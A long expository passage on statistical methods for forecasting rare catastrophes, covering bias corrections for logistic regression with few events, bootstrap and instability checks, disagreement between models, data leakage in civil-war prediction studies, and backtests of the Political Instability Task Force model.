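For a 1% event in 1,000 records, the bias is −0.05, so the estimated odds are typically about 5% too low. The standard error is 0.32, about six times as large. The bias depends mainly on the number of events, not their rarity, because for small p it is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 200 wars in 20,000 country-years, it would almost vanish.

With predictors in the model, the corrected coefficients are

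β̃ = β̂ + (XᵀWX)⁻¹ Σ hᵢ(½ − πᵢ)xᵢ

where β̂ is the ordinary estimate, xᵢ holds the predictor values for case i, πᵢ is the fitted probability for that case, and hᵢ is its leverage, a measure of how much the case can pull the fit towards itself. X stacks all the predictor values, and W is a diagonal table of weights πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). The formula starts from β̂, so it can't rescue a separated dataset, in which β̂ is infinite.

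King and Zeng also deal with datasets that contain every event but only a sample of the non-events. Suppose the first table above is such a dataset and the true base rate is 1%. The odds ratio of 16 is still correct, but the analyst has to subtract ln(9.9), or 2.29, from the intercept, because events are 9.9 times too common relative to non-events. Without this correction, an event appears to follow the sign 29% of the time, when the true figure is about 4%.

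The statistician David Firth had already found a way, in 1993, to build the bias correction into the fitting itself. His method maximises

ln L(β) + ½ ln |XᵀWX|

where L is the likelihood and the added term is a penalty that falls when fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The solution satisfies

Σ (yᵢ − πᵢ + hᵢ(½ − πᵢ)) xᵢ = 0

with yᵢ equal to 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. This amounts to adding two artificial copies of every case, one an event and one a non-event, each with a weight of hᵢ/2. For a two-by-two table it is exactly the traditional repair of adding 0.5 to each cell, so Firth's estimate for the separated table is 82.

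Half of the artificial weight in Firth's method belongs to events, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, there are 5 events in 100 cases without a risk factor and 1 event in 5 cases with it. The observed risks are 5% and 20%, but Firth's method gives 5.44% and 25%, and the average prediction is 11.6% too high. In their simulations of 45 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each, the average prediction was up to 19.4% too high. The error was largest when events were few, which is when analysts most need the method.

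They propose two remedies. One keeps Firth's coefficients and re-estimates only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed event rate. The other adds a predictor that marks the artificial copies and absorbs their effect on the event rate. Both removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of individual predictions, by up to 16% for the new intercept and up to 23% for the added predictor.

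King and Zeng suggested a further adjustment to the predictions to allow for uncertainty about the coefficients. It adds (½ − πᵢ)hᵢ to each probability, and Puhr and colleagues show that this exactly doubles the average bias of Firth's method. King and Zeng accepted some bias in return for smaller errors overall, and they recommended the adjustment for the vast majority of applications. But in these simulations it was almost the worst method for both bias and overall error. Puhr and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods depends on the setting, since the adjustment did better in a spot check where events and non-events were equally common.

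Ridge regression applies a more direct form of shrinkage, pulling the coefficients towards zero. It maximises

ln L(β) − (λ/2) Σ βⱼ²

and leaves the intercept out of the penalty. In the simulations it had the smallest errors for predictions in 44 of 45 scenarios and for coefficients in 38. But it overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, and its confidence intervals were unreliable.

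The analyst also has to choose λ, and under separation that choice largely determines the estimated odds ratio. For the separated table, a λ of 0.1 gives an odds ratio of about 84, a λ of 1 gives 11, and a λ of 10 gives 1.8. Analysts usually use the data to choose λ, but ten events provide little information for doing so.

Some conclusions hold whichever method is used. Puhr and colleagues reanalysed 440 heart operations with 16 complications, using five predictors (3.2 events per variable). The odds ratio for conventional surgical access compared with a newer closure device ranged from 3.1 under ridge regression to 5.7 under ordinary regression, and every interval lay above 1. The direction of the association was clear, but the choice of method alone changed the estimated odds ratio by a factor of nearly two.

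Every scenario in these simulations had more than 20 expected events, and the analysis left out the few datasets with separation. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how well any of the methods would do with five events, which is an important gap when studying catastrophes.

### Checking a fitted model

An analyst can find out how much a fitted model depends on particular events by refitting it many times. The easiest check, and the one to do first, is to leave out each event in turn and refit. In the original table, removing any of the eight events that showed the sign lowers the odds ratio from 16 to 14, and removing either of the other two raises it to 32. The analyst should then read up on the events whose removal changes the estimate most, since an error in dating or coding one of them would matter most.

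Removing one event at a time can miss the combined effect of several events. Removing both of the events without the sign makes the odds ratio infinite, but removing any single event does not. If several events belong to one episode, such as a banking crisis that spread across five countries, the analyst should remove the whole episode at once.

The next step is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a coefficient would vary between samples. The analyst draws 110 records at random from the 110 in the table, allowing repeats, and refits the model, then repeats the process a thousand times or more. About 13% of the samples will contain neither of the two events that occurred without the sign, so their odds ratios will be infinite. These samples have to stay in the count, because the coefficient will look more stable than it is if the software discards them as errors.

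With country-year data, the analyst should resample whole countries, because successive years in one country are not independent. Even then, the bootstrap only reuses past events. If all ten wars began in poor countries during the Cold War, resampling cannot show how wars begin in richer countries or in other periods.

The analyst can use the same samples to count how often each coefficient changes sign. In the worked example, this would happen in fewer than one sample in a thousand, although the coefficient's size has no upper limit in 13% of the samples. That would support claiming that the sign ranks cases correctly, but not making claims about probabilities. A coefficient can also keep the same sign in every sample because the same bias affects all of them, for example if historians look harder for warning signs when they know that a war followed.

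If the analyst chose the predictors by searching the data, they have to repeat the search in every bootstrap sample and count how often each variable is selected. One common search method, stepwise selection, adds or removes variables according to their statistical significance or a similar measure. According to the statistics blog freerangestats.info (2024), stepwise selection increases false positives, drops variables that belong in the model and biases the coefficients, and these problems are worse in small samples with correlated predictors. Selection counts reveal some of this instability, but they can mislead when two variables contain nearly the same information, because each may be selected about half the time and the analyst may discard both.

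The last step is to change the control variables, the other predictors in the model. Extreme-bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer devised, does this systematically. The analyst keeps the variable of interest and a small core of controls in every model, and adds each possible combination of, say, three others from a longer list in turn. A list of 20 gives 1,140 models. For each model, the analyst computes the coefficient plus and minus two standard errors. If the lowest and highest of these values across all models have opposite signs, Leamer counts the variable as fragile.

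This standard is strict because a variable can fail on one badly chosen model out of 1,140. A milder version measures the share of estimates on one side of zero. Hegre and Sambanis applied it to civil war in 2006, keeping the definition of war and the period fixed. Panel (2019), in *Études statistiques des causes du déclenchement des conflits internes*, cites their work among other reviews and names income per person and population size as the most decisive risk factors.

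Even income can lose its significance when the controls change. *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models* (Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues, 2020) covers 175 countries, of which 71 had a civil conflict between 1992 and 2017 and 35 had a civil war. It uses income measured in 1991.

| Outcome | Controls | Change in probability per unit of log income | Standard error | p-value |
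|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil conflict | None | −15.2 points | 1.8 | below 0.001 |
| Civil conflict | Political rights, infant mortality | −5.7 points | 3.8 | 0.149 |
| Civil war | None | −6.1 points | 2.3 | 0.013 |
| Civil war | Years of peace before 1992 | −1.6 points | 2.4 | 0.496 |

The p-value is the chance of an association at least this strong if income had no real relation to conflict. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Jetter and colleagues say they hand-picked these regressions to make the point.

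The two estimates lost significance for different reasons. For civil conflict, the estimate shrank by almost two thirds and its standard error doubled. If the standard error had stayed at 1.8, the smaller estimate would still have been significant. Income and infant mortality are closely correlated (−0.82), so the data contain few countries that could help separate their effects. For civil war, the standard error hardly changed, but the estimate fell by about three quarters.

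Neither result shows that income is irrelevant. Poverty may lead to conflict partly through high infant mortality, in which case controlling for infant mortality would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. A short peace may be a cause of poverty, a result of it, or both. Extreme-bounds analysis treats all these models as equally informative, so the analyst has to decide which controls make causal sense. The method also can't include a variable that nobody has measured.

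Jetter and colleagues searched all combinations of 34 variables, about 17 billion models, with a Bayesian method that estimates the probability that each variable belongs in the model. Past conflict was the strongest predictor, and colonial origin and the population shares of Christians, Muslims and Jews mattered more than economic and political factors. Goldstone, however, finds that regime type is the strongest predictor in the Political Instability Task Force model. Only 35 countries in the data had a civil war, about one per candidate variable, and searching more models does not add events. The ranking of religion and income is therefore tentative.

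### Statistical significance and predictive value

A coefficient can pass all these checks and still contribute little to prediction. Suppose that 5,000 country-years contain 180 outbreaks of conflict, and that a risk factor is present in half of the country-years. Conflict breaks out in 4.4% of the country-years with the factor and 2.8% of those without it. The odds ratio is 1.6 and the p-value is about 0.003, which most journals would accept as strong evidence of an association. But the AUROC is only 0.56, barely better than chance. Significance depends on sample size as well as the strength of the relationship, so a weak predictor can be highly significant in a large dataset.

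Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, compared each variable's statistical significance with its contribution to predictive power in two of the most influential civil war models. Collier and Hoeffler's model emphasises economic opportunities for rebellion, and Fearon and Laitin's emphasises conditions that favour insurgents over the state. An analyst can measure a variable's contribution by deleting it, refitting the model and recording how far the AUROC falls. Ward and colleagues found that significance could be a misleading guide to which variables helped to predict war. They also argued that such research had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would break out.

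Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, reran both models with four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it on the other three. The AUROC was about 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's, so both rank cases much better than chance. Kindel warns that choosing variables on the full dataset before splitting it drastically inflates such scores, because the withheld part has already influenced the model.

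Fearon and Laitin's model did worse on later wars. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) tested its predictions for 2000 to 2009, when there were 33 outbreaks. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the model caught two, both in Nigeria, and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10%, the paper's tables show 15 outbreaks caught and 256 false alarms, a precision of about 5.5%. The AUROC for the decade was 0.65.

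These figures probably make the model look somewhat worse than it is. Probabilities above 50% are uncommon for an event as rare as civil war, so the higher threshold was bound to miss most outbreaks. The test also held each country's risk at its 1999 level and added it up over every year without a war, so the number of alarms grew over the decade. By this method the model predicted 81 outbreaks. Fearon and Laitin had also set out to explain civil war rather than forecast it.

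Omitting important variables could also explain the weak predictions, so Panel tried a wider set of political, economic and demographic factors. Her data cover 156 countries from 1971 to 2014, with 180 outbreaks in just over 5,000 country-years. Several variables had strong and significant effects, but the model greatly underestimated the risk of conflict and failed to identify the countries most at risk. van der Maat (2018) criticises conflict research for attributing the timing of wars to noise or outside shocks, and so concluding that war will eventually occur wherever it can. Even a stable coefficient from such a model would do little to help a government decide when to act.

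## When predictors and models disagree

Resampling checks only one model at a time. Two models can pass, fit the same history equally well, and still give very different probabilities for the next case.

### Two models with one history

Suppose that two warning signs, each on a scale from 0 to 3, have had equal scores in every case on record. One analyst builds model A on the first sign, and another builds model B on the second. Their data are identical, so both arrive at the same formula:

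log(odds) = −4.5 + 1.3x

Then a new case scores 3 on the first sign and 0 on the second. Model A gives it log-odds of −0.6, or a probability of 35%. Model B gives it log-odds of −4.5, or a probability of 1%. We cannot tell from past cases which model is right, because the two models' probabilities were identical for each of those cases.

Putting both signs into a single model doesn't help. When the signs are always equal in the data, only the sum of their coefficients affects the fit, so any pair that adds up to 1.3 fits equally well. If b₁ is the coefficient of the first sign, the new case has log-odds of −4.5 + 3b₁. If neither coefficient is negative, the probability can be anything from 1% to 35%. With coefficients of 2.6 and −1.3, it is 96%. Ridge regression would divide the weight equally between the signs and, with a light penalty, give about 7%. That figure comes from the penalty,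 since coefficients that give 1% or 35% fit the data just as well.

Predictors are rarely perfectly correlated in practice, but a strong correlation causes nearly the same problem. If two models are fitted to Jetter and colleagues' civil conflict data, and one relies on income while the other relies on infant mortality, they may disagree badly about a rich country with high infant mortality. Something similar could happen with AI if systems that do well on biology tests have always done well on general reasoning tests too, and a developer then trains a system that is good only at biology.

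### Measuring disagreement

Different models can fit the same data almost equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. An analyst who wants the best five predictors out of 30 has 142,506 combinations to choose from, and Breiman observed that many of them usually fit within about 1% of the best. Researchers now call the models within a chosen margin of the best one the Rashomon set, and they use the term predictive multiplicity when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case.

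In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of how much models that fit about equally well disagree in their yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one rival model reverses the favoured model's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single rival reverses. Suppose that three rival models each reverse the favoured model's prediction for five of 100 countries, a different five each time. The ambiguity is then 15% and the discrepancy 5%. Both measures depend on the margin, which is how much worse than the favoured model a rival can fit and still be included. When events are few, the margin should be wide, because small differences in fit mean little.

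The simplest measure of disagreement between models that give probabilities is the range of their predictions for each case, which runs from 1% to 35% in the example above. For models that rank cases, comparing the top of each list is more useful. If two models each list the 20 countries most at risk and the lists share 12, switching models would replace eight of the 20. The full rankings could still correlate strongly, because the models may agree about a hundred countries that are plainly safe.

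An analyst can also measure how far a new case lies from past data. Suppose the two signs each have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The new case, with scores of 3 and 0, is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on each sign, so an analyst who checked the signs one at a time would find nothing odd. But the difference between the signs has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the new case's difference of 3 is more than nine standard deviations from the mean difference of zero. A case with scores of 3 and 3 would be just as far from the mean on each sign but would be quite ordinary.

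A large distance between a new case and past cases is a good reason to distrust every model's prediction. We can take less reassurance from a small distance, because the new case can resemble past cases on every recorded sign and still differ in something nobody recorded.

### Instability within one method

Even a single method can produce many different models when applied to different samples of the same size. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) defines four levels at which predictions can be stable: the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, the average risk in a subgroup, and the risk for one individual.

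They illustrate the levels with a simulated population in which half of the people have the event and only one of the eleven predictors is related to it. They drew 1,000 samples, fitted a model to each using the lasso (a form of shrinkage that sets some coefficients to zero), and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people.

With samples of 100, 95% of the models estimated an average risk between 42% and 58%. For a subgroup with low values of the real predictor, the average estimate ranged mostly from 10% to 30%. Estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. With samples of 5,000, the average risk was between 49% and 51%, but estimates for a person with a 50% risk could still be off by about 10 percentage points. A model therefore needs far more data to estimate a particular country's risk reliably than to estimate the average. Even the samples of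 100 contained about 50 events each, far more than most records of catastrophes.

Analysts who have only one dataset can look for the same problem with an instability plot. They draw at least 200 bootstrap samples, repeat every step of the model-building in each, and use each new model to predict every case in the original data. They then plot the original predictions on the horizontal axis and the new predictions on the vertical axis. If the points stay close to the diagonal, the predictions are stable. A tall column of points at one original prediction means that the prediction depends heavily on which cases were in the sample.

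Riley and Collins tried this on records of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used the same records in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*. Both teams also took small random subsets to see what a typical study would have found. The table gives the average gap between the original and bootstrap predictions, and the approximate range of predictions for a patient with a given original risk.

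| Patients | Deaths | Average gap | Original risk | Range across bootstrap models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | 2,851 | 0.3 points | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| 752 | 53 | 1.9 points | 40% | 20% to 60% |
| 500 | 35 | 2.3 points | 20% | 0% to 80% |
| 300 | 21 | 3 points | 50% | 10% to 80% |

The average gaps look harmless because most patients had a low predicted risk under every model. The large gaps are mostly among higher-risk patients, the people a risk score is meant to find.

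The AUROC does not show this because it averages over all pairs of patients, so large errors about individuals barely affect it. In the sample of 500 patients it was 0.82, slightly higher than in the full data, and it was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the bootstrap models. Riley and colleagues therefore also compute how often the bootstrap models place each patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 10%, some patients whose original estimated risk was 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below it.

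A model's settings also affect the size of the gap. Riley and Collins fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to data on the 752 patients. With the software's default settings, the average gap was 4.7 points. Limiting each tree to a depth of three cut it to 1.9, the same as for the lasso.

An instability plot covers only one way of building a model, so it would not detect the disagreement between models A and B. The two signs are equal in the original data, so they are equal in every bootstrap sample. With a long enough history, model A would give the new case about 35% every time and look stable. An analyst would discover the problem only by building model B.

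### Twelve methods for financial crises

*Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2017) compares many methods on the same crises, because analysts usually build warning models with one method in isolation. The 2015 draft covers 15 European Union countries and 15 crises. Its 12 methods range from conventional ones such as logistic regression to machine learning ones such as neural networks and k-nearest neighbours, which estimates a country's risk from the most similar past cases. The paper also tests four ways of combining the methods: using whichever had done best so far, taking a majority vote, averaging the probabilities, and averaging them with more weight on the better methods.

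Machine learning generally did better than the conventional methods, and the combinations did better still.

Holopainen and Sarlin also resampled the data 500 times to estimate the sampling error in each method's overall score and in its probability for a particular country at a particular time. They used the error in the scores to judge whether one method's lead over another could be luck, and the error in the probabilities to judge whether a country was clearly above or below the alarm threshold. The scores improved when they dropped the signals that were too close to the threshold to call.

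This is a more careful treatment of uncertainty than most comparisons offer, but 15 crises are very few for ranking 12 methods. A method that caught 12 of the 15 would have a sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 96%. Comparing methods on the same crises is more precise than that interval implies, because they share the easy and hard cases, but the ranking then depends on the few crises that some methods caught and others missed. The resampling also assumes that the crisis dates and economic data are correct. If economists misdated two crises, all 12 methods and every resampled version of them were fitted to the same wrong dates.

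Beutel, List and von Schweinitz reached the opposite result in 2019, when they compared logistic regression with several machine learning methods using data on banking crises in advanced economies over 45 years. Machine learning often fitted the past very closely, but logistic regression was better at forecasting later crises from earlier data. It is therefore doubtful that machine learning is superior in this field.

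### Superiority that came from an error

In research on civil war, machine learning's apparent advantage over logistic regression came largely from mistakes. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found 12 recent studies that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression. They found serious errors in all four and in none of the other eight.

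The errors were all forms of data leakage, in which a model or its test data contain information that a real forecaster would not have. In the earliest of the four, from 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a random forest. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values at all. They filled the gaps by running an imputation method on the training and test data together. The method estimates each missing value from the rest of the dataset, which included whether a war had broken out.

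The method used the training data to find how each predictor differed between war and peace. In the test data, it then filled in values typical of war or peace, depending on which had actually occurred. These values leaked the answer to the random forest, which was supposed to predict it.

Logistic regression gained less from the leak because of how the filled-in values were distributed. For agricultural exports as a share of the economy, an important predictor, the real values overlapped heavily between war and peace. The filled-in values did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow range. A random forest can associate a narrow range of values with peace, while logistic regression can only fit a risk that steadily rises or falls as the value increases.

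Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. They created equal numbers of war and peace cases and gave each case a value that was, on average, one standard deviation higher for war. The best possible forecaster using only this value would be right about 69% of the time. They then deleted some of the values, filled the gaps in the same way, and tested a random forest on the result. Its apparent accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

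Two later studies, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, had the same data leak because they reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had published with its missing values filled in. Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values again without letting test data influence the training data, then recalculated the AUROCs.

| Study | Machine learning model | Reported | Corrected | Logistic regression model | Reported | Corrected |
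|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.64 | Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Random forest | 0.91 | 0.75 | Fearon and Laitin | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | Hegre and Sambanis | 0.80 | 0.81 |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, still led by 0.01 in the last row. It lost that lead when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. In that test, AdaBoost scored 0.77 and the Hegre and Sambanis model scored 0.80.

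In the fourth study, Kaufman and colleagues used predictors that revealed the outcome more directly. One was the estimated duration of the war, which is missing whenever no war began. Without such predictors, AdaBoost's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. A rule that forecast war wherever there had been war the year before was 97.5% accurate.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse testing a model on data that are 95% missing, even when the gaps are filled properly, so the corrected figure of 0.64 is a poor guide to how well a random forest can predict civil war. Their results remove the published evidence that machine learning had helped, but they don't show that it can never help.

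A model's lead can also be due to chance. In one of the other eight studies, Blair and Sambanis reported that a model based on theories of escalation beat four others, with an AUROC of 0.85. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four. Nine of the 12 studies had reported no uncertainty for such comparisons.

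### Responses to disagreement

The most common response is to average the models' predictions. In the two-sign example, the average of 35% and 1% is 18%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 7%, so the analyst has to choose which average to use. Weighting the models by past performance doesn't help, because their records are identical. If either A or B is right, 18% is off by about 17 points. Averaging limits the worst error but adds no information about which sign matters.

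Averaging models' predictions reduces error most when the models make different mistakes. If 12 models have independent errors of similar size, averaging reduces the typical error by about 71% compared with a single model. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only about 10%. Models trained on the same few crises probably have highly correlated errors. Riley and colleagues similarly note that random forests and other methods with built-in averaging reduce instability but cannot remove it when the dataset is small.

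Averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share, and can hide it by making the forecast look well supported. Kapoor and Narayanan recalculated three machine learning models from Wang's study, with reported AUROCs of 0.92, 0.94 and 0.94. An analyst who averaged them would have taken their agreement as confirmation, but all three had learned from the same leaked data. The three studies in the table agreed with one another for the same reason. Wrong crisis dates and causes that every model omits have the same effect. Before averaging, an analyst should list what the models have in common, especially their data, their definition of the event and their method for filling gaps, because agreement is stronger evidence when these differ.

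The second option is to report the range and check whether the disagreement affects the decision. A precaution that would certainly prevent the catastrophe is worth taking under both models if it costs less than 1% of the damage, and under neither if it costs more than 35%. The disagreement matters only for precautions that cost something in between. The range covers only the models that people have built, so it is not a confidence interval.

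An analyst can also abstain, giving no forecast when the models disagree or the case is too far from past data. This usually improves the score on the remaining cases, as it did for Holopainen and Sarlin, but the improvement can be misleading. If a method gives a clear signal for only 10 of 15 crises and catches nine of them, its sensitivity is 90% among the cases it covered but 60% among all crises. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Abstaining is also most likely when a case is unlike anything in the past, as the first catastrophe of a new kind would be. Anyone using a model that abstains needs to decide beforehand what to do when it gives no forecast, and assuming that the risk is low would be a bad default.

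Only cases where the models' predictions differ can show which model is right. A catastrophe in the new case would favour model A by about 32 to 1. No catastrophe would favour model B by only about 1.5 to 1, but seven such cases without a catastrophe would favour B by about 20 to 1. Cases with a smaller gap between the signs are less useful. With scores of 2 and 1, the models predict probabilities of 13% and 4%, and it would take about 30 cases without a catastrophe to reach the same 20 to 1 odds for B. Analysts should therefore look first for the cases on which their models disagree most, whether in countries and periods that the original data left out or among cases whose outcome is not yet known.

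## Testing models on withheld history and on the future

Analysts can sometimes test a model without waiting for new cases, by withholding part of the past from it and checking how well it forecasts that part.

### How a backtest works

Suppose an analyst has records from 1955 to 2004 and wants to know how well a model would have forecast civil wars after 1994. She sets the later years aside, fits the model to the data through 1994, forecasts every country's risk of war in 1995, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Then she moves the cutoff forward a year, refits the model and forecasts 1996. After ten rounds she has a decade of forecasts, each made using only earlier data, and she can pool them to compute the sensitivity, precision and AUROC.

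Cross-validation that splits cases at random is a weaker test because the model can be trained on data from 1996 and then tested on 1995. Most countries change little from one year to the next, so the training data will also contain near-copies of many test cases.

The lead time also limits which data the model can learn from. A forecast for 1995 made at the end of 1993 can use outcomes only up to 1993. If the analyst adds the outcomes of 1994, she is testing a forecast that nobody could have made until the end of 1994.

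A model's results also need to be compared with a benchmark. Flagging a fifth of all countries at random would catch about a fifth of the wars, and a crude rule, such as flagging every country that was violent last year, may do much better.

### What hindsight lets in

A backtest should use each figure as it stood on the freeze date, but many databases keep only the latest version. Governments revise economic statistics for years. Experts may rate how repressive a country was in 1990 long afterwards, and knowing that war broke out there in 1992 may bias their ratings. The Early Warning Project, run jointly by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries each year by their risk of mass killing. According to its *Methodology*, staff avoided data that they judged open to this bias.

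Even accurate data may arrive too late. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) came out on 17 December 2024, almost halfway through the two years it covers, because it relies on data about 2023 that other organisations published during 2024. A backtest that treated those data as available on 1 January 2024 would overstate the warning its users had by nearly a year.

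Hindsight also affects the choice of variables. An analyst who picks predictors today knows which wars happened, and freezing the data before estimating the coefficients doesn't remove that knowledge. Knowledge of the outcomes also influences the model when she runs a backtest, dislikes the result, changes the model and runs it again. If she tries 20 useless models on a decade with 21 wars, and each flags a random fifth of the countries, any one model has only about a 4% chance of catching eight or more wars, nearly twice the expected 4.2. But there is about a 58% chance that at least one of the 20 will catch that many, and she would be tempted to publish that one.

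The list of events used to score a backtest can change too. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* review for 2020 recorded no new mass killing that year. The project's *State of the World* (2022), covering 2021, later dated the start of one in Ethiopia's Tigray region to 2020, and its *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) dated the start of one in Burkina Faso to 2019. The researchers count an episode only if an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians from a targeted group within a year, but they then backdate its start to the first year with more than 100 deaths. A backtest run in early 2021 would therefore have counted no new mass killing in Ethiopia in 2020 or in Burkina Faso in 2019, while the same backtest run today would count both, even with identical forecasts.

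### The Political Instability Task Force

The best-known backtest in conflict research comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics and analysts funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented a model that forecasts instability from conditions two years earlier. The researchers counted civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the fall of a democracy to authoritarian rule, and merged events that overlapped or followed within five years. This gave 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, a base rate of 1.9%. They had reliable data from two years before the episode for 117 of them.

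They used a case-control design, borrowed from medicine. For each onset, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same year, which gave 351 controls. They then looked for the variables that best separated the onsets from the controls, and kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority.

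| Predictor | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 18 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 | 2.9 to 15 |
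| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | Fewer than four | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

Factionalism here means sharply polarised competition between blocs that refuse to compromise. Its odds ratio is large even at the lower end of the interval, but the upper end is more than seven times as high. For conflict in bordering states, the upper end is about 40 times the lower end, because only 11 of the onsets occurred in countries with that many neighbours in conflict.

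The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coders who identify factionalism take low-level violence into account, so the model may partly use violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest, and the odds ratios for regime type barely changed. This answers Vreeland's objection well, but coders may still have seen more factionalism in countries they knew had later collapsed.

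### From 80% accuracy to 8% precision

The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls, at a threshold that made the two error rates about equal. In this sample it flagged about 94 onsets and 64 controls, so 59% of its alarms were correct. But onsets made up a quarter of the sample, compared with 1.9% of real country-years. In 10,000 real country-years there would be about 190 onsets and 9,810 country-years without one. At the same error rates, the model would flag 153 of the onsets and 1,785 of the other country-years, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

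Even this figure is uncertain because the controls are not typical quiet cases. Goldstone and colleagues matched controls to onsets by region, so they compared African onsets with African controls. Many of the world's quiet country-years are in places that look far safer, such as western Europe, where the model would probably raise fewer false alarms. But a control also had to come from a country that stayed stable for at least two years before the year of measurement and four years after it. A forecaster can't exclude countries that will become unstable the year after next, which are probably among the hardest to classify. Precision would be about 13% if the true false-alarm rate were 10%, and about 6% if it were 25%.

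The same adjustment applies to the paper's most striking result, that 87% of the cases with scores in the top tenth of the sample had an onset two years later. The ratio of quiet cases to onsets is about 17 times as high in the real world as in the sample, so the adjustment would cut the 87% to about 28%.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

Goldstone and colleagues next ran a backtest on all countries with more than 500,000 people, except very new states and those with an episode already under way. They fitted the model to data up to 1994 and ranked the countries by their risk of an onset in 1995. They repeated this for each year up to 2004, adding a year of data each time. They treated the top fifth of each ranking as alarms.

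| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Rest | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model caught 18 of the 21 onsets, a sensitivity of 86%, with an exact 95% interval from 64% to 97%. Its precision was 18 out of 251, or 7%, with an interval from 4% to 11%, close to the estimate of 8%. Precision in the top tenth was about 11% (14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years), far below both 87% and 28%. The ranking was still very informative. A random list of the same length would catch 18 or more onsets about twice in ten billion tries, and a country outside the top fifth had a 0.3% chance of an onset.

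The result is weaker evidence than the procedure suggests, because Goldstone and colleagues chose the four variables and the regime categories using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. They re-estimated only the coefficients each year. They added the other four onsets when they later updated their list of events. The model had put three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but the interval for three out of four runs from 19% to 99%.

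Users would also have had at most a year's notice, despite the two-year lead time. The forecast for 1995 used conditions in 1993 but coefficients estimated on outcomes up to 1994, so an analyst could not have produced it before the end of 1994. The extra year of outcomes probably had little effect on the scores, since it added only two or three onsets to about a hundred. When Goldstone and colleagues measured the predictors four years ahead instead of two, accuracy in the matched sample fell only to 75%, so longer notice may be possible.

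Some of the 233 false alarms may have been early warnings of onsets that came later. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Whether such an early alarm is useful depends on how long a government can keep precautions in place.

### A model that stopped working as well

Nine years later, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reassessed the model over a longer period in *The Future is a Moving Target*. They found that its predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the published test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

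Bowlsby and colleagues find that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 do not fully account for the decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model rates full autocracies and full democracies as the safest regimes, with no confident distinction between the two. Bowlsby and colleagues also find similar problems in two other forecasting models, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict, and conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

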